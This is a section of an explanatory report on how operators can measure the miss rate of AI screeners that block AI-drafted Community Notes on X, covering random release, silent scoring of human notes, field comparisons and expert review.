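Measuring a screener's miss rate requires judging the drafts it blocked, or drafts similar enough to stand in for them. Random release does this directly. Other tests take less of volunteers' time but rely on substitutes, such as human-written notes or judges who aren't volunteers.

### Random release

In a random release, the operator sends a random sample of blocked drafts to volunteers, who rate them without knowing that the screener rejected them. Take screener A from the earlier example, which passed 150 of 1,000 drafts and blocked 850. If the operator releases each blocked draft with a probability of 10%, about 85 go out. Suppose volunteers approve four. Each of the four stands for ten blocked drafts, so the screener blocked an estimated 40 good ones. Volunteers also approved 60 of the drafts that passed, so the estimated miss rate is 40 / (40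 + 60), or 40%. In general:

estimated misses = sum of (1 / release probability) over the released drafts that volunteers approved

estimated miss rate = estimated misses / (estimated misses + approved drafts that passed)

Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. It works regardless of why the screener blocks a draft, as long as the operator knows each draft's release probability and none of these probabilities is zero. If the operator never releases abusive drafts, for example, the estimate covers only the other drafts.

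Four approvals are too few to give a useful estimate of the miss rate. The 95% confidence interval for the share of good drafts among the rejects runs from 1.3% to 11.6%, so the miss rate could be between about 15% and 62%.

A larger sample could separate screeners A and B, which had the same approval rate. Good drafts make up 4.7% of A's rejects (40 of 850) and 7.6% of B's (70 of 925). The number of drafts to release from each screener is:

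n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, and 7.85 is the constant for a 5% significance level and 80% power, so the test would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. It needs about 1,100 drafts per screener, or 11,000 ratings at ten per draft. A cruder test that only has to distinguish a screener with 4.7% good drafts among its rejects from one with twice that share would need about 460 drafts each.

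### What random release costs

Rater overload is a good reason not to release every withheld draft, but a weak objection to releasing a sample. In R Street's data, volunteers supplied about 4.6 million ratings every four weeks, so the sample's 11,000 ratings would be about 0.24% of the total. The Community Writer left roughly 158,000 drafts unsubmitted in June, and releasing 0.7% of those would provide the whole sample in four weeks.

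Getting ratings to the right drafts is harder, because many released drafts would stall for lack of raters, as ordinary notes do. X would have to direct volunteers to these drafts and stop the Deletion Model from ending voting on them early.

Ten ratings may also be too few to judge a draft fairly. Li and Bakker found that 18.7% of their AI notes with at least ten ratings reached Helpful status, compared with 27.9% of those with at least 30. Popular posts and good notes attract more ratings, which explains part of the gap, but some drafts that fail at ten ratings would probably succeed at 30. Using 30 ratings per draft would raise the total to 33,000 ratings per screener, still about 0.7% of four weeks' supply.

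Under X's current rules, random releases can also reduce the operator's quota. Suppose a writer with a 20% hit rate and a quota of 500 notes a day uses 5% of its submissions for random releases, and 4.7% of those succeed. Its hit rate would fall to about 19.2% and its quota to about 454 notes a day. At that rate, it would need nearly seven weeks to release 1,100 random drafts. X could remove this penalty by leaving random releases out of the hit rate.

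X already has most of what it needs to test its rejectors, because the Community Writer may submit a second note on a random 10% of posts. If X ignored the rejectors' verdicts on a small, random share of those second notes, it would learn how often the rejectors block a note that volunteers would have approved. Supernotes ran a similar test outside X, in which people compared the jury's choice with a randomly chosen draft.

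### Releasing some drafts more often than others

Good drafts are probably more common just below the cutoff than far below it, so an operator can learn more from the same number of ratings by releasing more drafts near the cutoff. Suppose A's 850 blocked drafts include 150 that scored just below the cutoff, 24 of them good, and 700 that scored lower, 16 of them good.

| Blocked drafts | Number | Good drafts | Release probability | Expected releases | Misses each approval stands for |
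|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the cutoff | 150 | 24 | 20% | 30 | 5 |
| Further below | 700 | 16 | 8% | 56 | 12.5 |

The variance of the estimate is about a fifth lower than it would be if the operator released the same 86 drafts evenly, so the operator could get the same precision as an even release with about a fifth fewer ratings.

Releasing almost nothing from the lower group to increase the saving would be a mistake. If operators released only 1% of it, or seven drafts, volunteers would approve none of the seven about 85% of the time, and the test would miss all 16 good drafts. In the other 15% of cases, each approval would count as 100 misses. The dissenting framings may also be concentrated in this group. A model trained on few notes about local road closures could give the closed-bridge draft a very low score, and a test that samples only drafts near the cutoff would never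 include it.

Operators can also sample rejected drafts by viewpoint. If they suspect that a screener underestimates right-leaning raters' approval, they can draw one sample from drafts it rejected because it predicted the right would dislike them, and another from drafts it rejected because it predicted the left would. If the first sample contains many more good drafts, the screener has the one-sided error in the earlier example. Each sample needs a few hundred to 1,100 drafts, so testing both sides requires about twice as many drafts as a single overall estimate.

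Each draft also needs enough ratings from both sides. If 30% of volunteers lean right and ten volunteers rate each draft, 38% of the drafts will have ratings from two or fewer right-leaning volunteers. The bridging score gives the two sides about equal weight, so those one or two people would determine about half of the result. Asking for a fixed number of ratings from each side avoids this.

### Scoring human notes silently

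An easier test uses notes that people wrote. The screener scores each note when a volunteer proposes it but doesn't block any. After other volunteers have rated the notes, the operator counts those that reached Helpful status but that the screener would have rejected. Human notes don't pass through the AI writers' filters, so raters also see the ones the screener would have rejected.

This test uses no extra ratings, and good notes are plentiful. According to R Street, people wrote about 392,000 notes in seven months, and 8.9% of them, or about 35,000, became Helpful. A random sample of 1,000 of these would be enough to estimate the screener's miss rate to within about three percentage points. By comparison, releasing 1,100 of the drafts A rejected would uncover only about 52 good ones.

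X has already tested two filters this way. It ran a silent test of its post model, on posts rather than drafts, which suggested that the model dropped about 24% of the posts in the largest feed that had a Helpful human note. Miller and colleagues also simulated the Deletion Model on past notes by all writers, to compare the Community Writer's rate of poor notes with everyone else's. The Helpfulness Rejector could go through the same test, since it predicts the outcome of a given note on a given post and doesn't need to know who wrote the note.

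Outsiders can also run a version of the test. X publishes its scoring algorithm and the data behind it for anyone to audit, and any developer with API access can get ClaimOpinion scores.

A test can overstate the Helpfulness Rejector's accuracy in live use if the Rejector scores notes after they are published. It can search the web and X, so it may find the note itself on the post, or news coverage that appeared later. Researchers who wait for the public data have this problem by default, because X releases note statuses 48 hours late, while half of the human notes that get a verdict have it within 6.3 hours. X can avoid the problem by scoring each human note as it arrives and storing the score. A researcher who works from old data should turn off the search tools and use a version of the model trained before the notes appeared.

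### How human notes differ from AI drafts

A screener that works well on human notes may work badly on AI drafts, or vice versa, because the two differ in several ways that a model could detect.

| | AI notes | Human notes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in characters | 363 | 245 | R Street |
| Notes with at least one link | 100% | 87.8% | R Street |
| Notes that flag manipulated media | 39.4% | 13.3% | R Street |
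| School grade needed to read the note | 10.0 | 7.4 | Li and Bakker |
| Notes that cite a page on X | 4.2% | 18.7% | Li and Bakker |

A screener that rejects every note without a link would reject about 12% of human notes in a silent test, some of them Helpful, and the operator would record those as misses. The same rule would reject very few AI drafts, because nearly all of them have links, so the test would overstate the screener's errors on AI drafts. A silent test can also understate those errors. AI drafts may contain mistakes that people rarely make, such as correcting an obvious joke, and a screener that has learned to reject such drafts may also reject good ones that look similar. Silent scoring would rarely reveal this, because few human notes resemble those drafts.

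The two groups also cover different subjects. R Street points out that people often use Community Notes to flag cryptocurrency scams, which AI writers mostly don't cover. No AI notes defended the post as not misleading, but 17.6% of human notes did, so the operator should leave those human notes out.

Weighting the human notes to resemble the AI drafts removes some of this bias. Suppose a screener blocks 50% of Helpful notes that are short and informal, and 20% of those that are long and formal. If 70% of Helpful human notes are short and informal, its miss rate on human notes is 41%. If only 20% of the good AI drafts are short and informal, the weighted rate is 26%. Weighting can correct only for differences the operator has measured, and it can't supply human notes that say things only an AI writer would have said.

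Silent scoring is therefore best for finding large failures. If a screener rejects 60% of the human notes that volunteers approved, its operator has good reason to run a random release. A low miss rate on human notes is weaker evidence that the screener works.

### Li and Bakker's field comparison

Comparing AI notes with human notes on the live platform seems to be another way to validate an AI writer and its filters. Li and Bakker ran the most careful test of this kind from 1 November 2025 to 31 January 2026. Their AI writer used Grok-4-fast to search for evidence and GPT-5-mini to decide whether a post needed a note and to write the note. Each note then had to pass checks on its links, length and ClaimOpinion score. The AI writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts, and 42,521 volunteers gave 108,169 ratings.

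Human notes did better on the raw count, but the AI notes usually arrived later and received fewer ratings, with a median of 22 compared with 51 for the human notes. Li and Bakker therefore repeated the comparison in several ways.

| Notes compared | AI notes | Human notes | AI notes rated Helpful | Human notes rated Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notes | 1,614 | 1,332 | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| At least 10 ratings | 1,127 | 1,146 | 18.7% | 20.9% |
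| At least 30 ratings | 680 | 858 | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| At least 50 ratings | 466 | 676 | 29.4% | 28.8% |
| Same post, written within an hour of each other | 190 | 215 | 21.6% | 22.8% |

The human lead disappears among notes with at least 30 ratings, and the remaining differences are too small to distinguish from chance, so most of the raw gap came from exposure. But a note that people like may attract more ratings, so the rows with minimum ratings can select for quality as well as exposure. Comparing notes written within an hour of each other avoids this problem but uses only 12% of the AI notes.

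### Same post, same raters

Li and Bakker's main comparison handles exposure more directly, by recalculating note scores using only volunteers who had rated every note on a post. If 60 volunteers rate a human note about the bus lanes, 20 rate an AI note that arrives later, and 15 rate both, only the ratings from those 15 count, so the same people judge both notes.

The recalculation used 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes. After the researchers adjusted for differences between posts, AI notes scored 0.019 higher than human notes, a small but statistically significant difference. The common raters were about as lenient as other volunteers and had a similar spread of political leanings, so they don't seem unusual.

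The method removes the bias from unequal exposure, including the algorithm's penalty on notes with few ratings, but not the effect of reading order. A volunteer who learns about the closed bridge from the human note may then find the AI note redundant or more convincing.

Another of the researchers' checks, which compared the scores X gave to each AI note and each human note on the same post, makes the AI lead look less secure. The AI note won 52.3% of the 1,020 pairs, but a post with five human notes contributes five pairs, and some of those notes may be weak. When every post counted equally, the AI note won only 46.4% of the time, and the average difference in score was almost zero. Because the scores come from the platform, the AI notes still had the disadvantage of arriving late. Together, these results suggest that this AI writer was about as good as the people who wrote on the same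 posts, and possibly slightly better.

### What the comparison can't show about the filters

The AI notes in this comparison had been through filters and the human notes hadn't. Suppose the AI's unfiltered drafts would have scored 0.18 on average, the same as the human notes, and the filters raised that to 0.21 by discarding the weakest. The researchers would have seen the same scores if the drafts had averaged 0.21 from the start and the filters had discarded drafts at random. Volunteers never rated the drafts that the filters rejected, so the data can't show how much of the AI notes' advantage came from filtering. The common-rater method doesn't solve this problem, because it only corrects for which volunteers rated a note.

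The tags that raters attached show what got through. On posts with both AI and human notes, raters who had some criticism called 15.4% of AI notes argumentative or biased, against 22.3% of human notes, and 22.4% of AI notes opinion or speculation, against 26.7%. The ClaimOpinion check is meant to catch these faults, but the prompts also discouraged them. However, raters ticked "not needed" more often for the AI notes, so the writer's step for dropping posts that didn't need a note evidently let through too many jokes and opinions.

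So the tags point to a filter that is too lenient about which posts to annotate. They can't reveal one that is too strict, because volunteers can't tag a note that was never written. Some of the posts the writer dropped may have deserved a note. To find out, the researchers could have had the writer draft notes on a random sample of those posts and submitted the notes for rating. At ten ratings per note, that would have been a small addition to the study's 108,169 ratings.

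### Raters whom X picks at random

Volunteers mostly choose what to rate, so the people who rate a note may differ from volunteers in general. X has added a safeguard against organised groups that exploit this. When a note is about to earn Helpful status, X compares its score with the score from raters whom X invites at random. A significantly lower score from the random sample counts against publication.

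Suppose a group that supports the bus lanes controls 40 accounts, some of which have built up right-leaning rating histories. All 40 rate the flat denial Helpful, so the bridging formula scores it as if both sides agreed. A random sample of volunteers would include few or none of these accounts, so their ratings would give the denial a lower score and expose the problem.

The sample has to be fairly large to be useful. In Li and Bakker's model, individual ratings of the same note vary with a standard deviation of about 0.34, even after allowing for viewpoint, so it takes about 45 random raters to distinguish a gap of 0.10 from chance. With ten raters, X could detect only gaps of about 0.21 or more.

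Random sampling works only against raters who concentrate on particular notes. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, a minority of 5–20% bad raters could suppress helpful notes they targeted. If bad raters make up 20% of all volunteers, they will also make up about 20% of a random sample. The safeguard is also designed to catch notes with too much support, and a group can bury a note before it gets near Helpful status.

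X's rule corrects the selection of raters for notes that volunteers can already see. It doesn't solve the most important problem in validating a screener, which is that a closed-bridge draft that a rejector blocked has no raters, however carefully X samples them.

However, random invitations could supply the ten or so ratings that random release needs for each draft, including drafts on posts that few people see. They would also make the comparison between passed and blocked drafts fairer. X's ordinary notifications give priority to notes by top writers, so a draft's chance of being noticed depends partly on its author's record. If one invited volunteer in ten responded, 1,100 drafts would require 110,000 invitations, or one for every 13 people in the enrolment records that R Street analysed. Volunteers who respond may still differ from those who don't, so X would need to check that both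 sides are responding at similar rates.

### Checking accuracy

All of these tests treat volunteers' approval as the right answer, but a screener could predict approval perfectly and still block accurate notes that one side doesn't want to hear. *The trust consensus paradox*, a report from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, found that accurate, well-sourced notes about politically charged events often went unpublished. A screener that rejected all such notes would do well in a random release, because volunteers wouldn't have approved them either.

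Professional reviewers can supply a separate standard. *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*, a news report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, describes researchers' review of a random sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines. The sample came from 45,783 notes, 1.4% of which mentioned the vaccines. Reviewers found that 93% of the sampled notes cited sources of high or moderate quality, and Miller and colleagues report that 97% were entirely accurate.

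That result is good news about the notes but is little evidence about a screener, because the reviewers didn't look at blocked drafts. Reviewers could easily apply the method to a screener, since they can read blocked drafts without anyone publishing them. About 190 passed drafts and 190 blocked ones would be enough to distinguish 97% accuracy from 90%.

Reviewers can often agree by chance if they call almost every note accurate. In the vaccine study, the reviewers agreed on accuracy 96% of the time before they resolved their differences, but they would have agreed about 94% of the time by chance if each had independently called 97% of notes accurate. A test sample that includes many blocked drafts should contain more errors, which would make agreement more informative.

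Expert labour is the main cost. R Street estimated that AI notes might save $577,000 to $3.4 million in professional fact-checking work over seven months. That is $100 to $600 for each of the roughly 5,700 AI notes that became Helpful. At those rates, reviewing 380 drafts would cost $38,000 to $228,000, though checking a finished draft should cost less than researching a claim from scratch.

A screener can be right to block an accurate draft if the draft is useless, such as one explaining that a joke isn't literally true. Reviewers would also have to judge whether the post needed a note and whether the draft addressed the post's main claim, and people reasonably disagree about both. For the bus-lane post, an expert could confirm that the bridge closed in March, but the importance of the closure is partly a matter of opinion.

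Reader surveys, like those in the 2022 Birdwatch study, measure whether a note changes what people believe. An operator could randomly assign readers to see a post with a passed draft, with a blocked draft, or with no note. If the blocked drafts corrected beliefs as well as the passed ones, the screener would be discarding useful notes, regardless of what volunteers might have thought of them. Effects on belief are small, so the groups have to be large. If 30% of readers believed the post's claim after seeing a passed draft and 35% after seeing a blocked one, the test would need about 1,400 readers in each group to detect the difference. An operator could run this test with paid readers and no volunteer ratings, but paid readers may try to give the answers they think the researchers want.

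### A small human check on AI judges

A few dozen people can be enough to show where AI judges and human judges disagree. In their CHOIR study of nine language models, Wigler and Tsfasman also had AI judges narrow the models' answers to a shortlist. Some answers came from models that had been given detailed personality profiles and some from models without them, and the judges didn't know which were which. Judges that had profiles themselves preferred the pool of answers written with profiles on 11 of 12 questions, and judges without profiles did so on 8 of 12.

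The researchers then recruited 25 people, who chose an answer to each of the 12 questions, again without knowing the sources. Of the 300 choices, 129 went to answers written with profiles, compared with about 133 expected from random picking. The AI judges' preference for one source did not appear in people's choices, but a test with 300 choices could have missed a modest preference.

The AI judges did better at picking individual answers. People chose the top pick of judges with profiles 37.3% of the time, compared with 28.3% for judges without profiles. A random pick would match a person's choice about 29% of the time, so the judges without profiles did no better than chance. The best possible score was about 51%, the average share of people who chose the most popular answer to each question.

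The gap between the two groups of judges came entirely from the seven questions on which they disagreed. On the other five, people chose the judges' shared favourite 44% of the time. Agreement between AI judges was therefore some evidence of what people would like, but a screener that relied on it would still miss people's choice more than half the time.

These questions, such as the meaning of life and how to manage a team, had no opposing sides and no factual answers, so the percentages don't apply to notes, but the design can be reused. An operator could show, say, 25 people from each side the passed and blocked drafts for a dozen posts, in random order and without labels, and count how often they prefer a blocked one. Those 600 choices would reveal a screener that consistently discards the drafts people like best.
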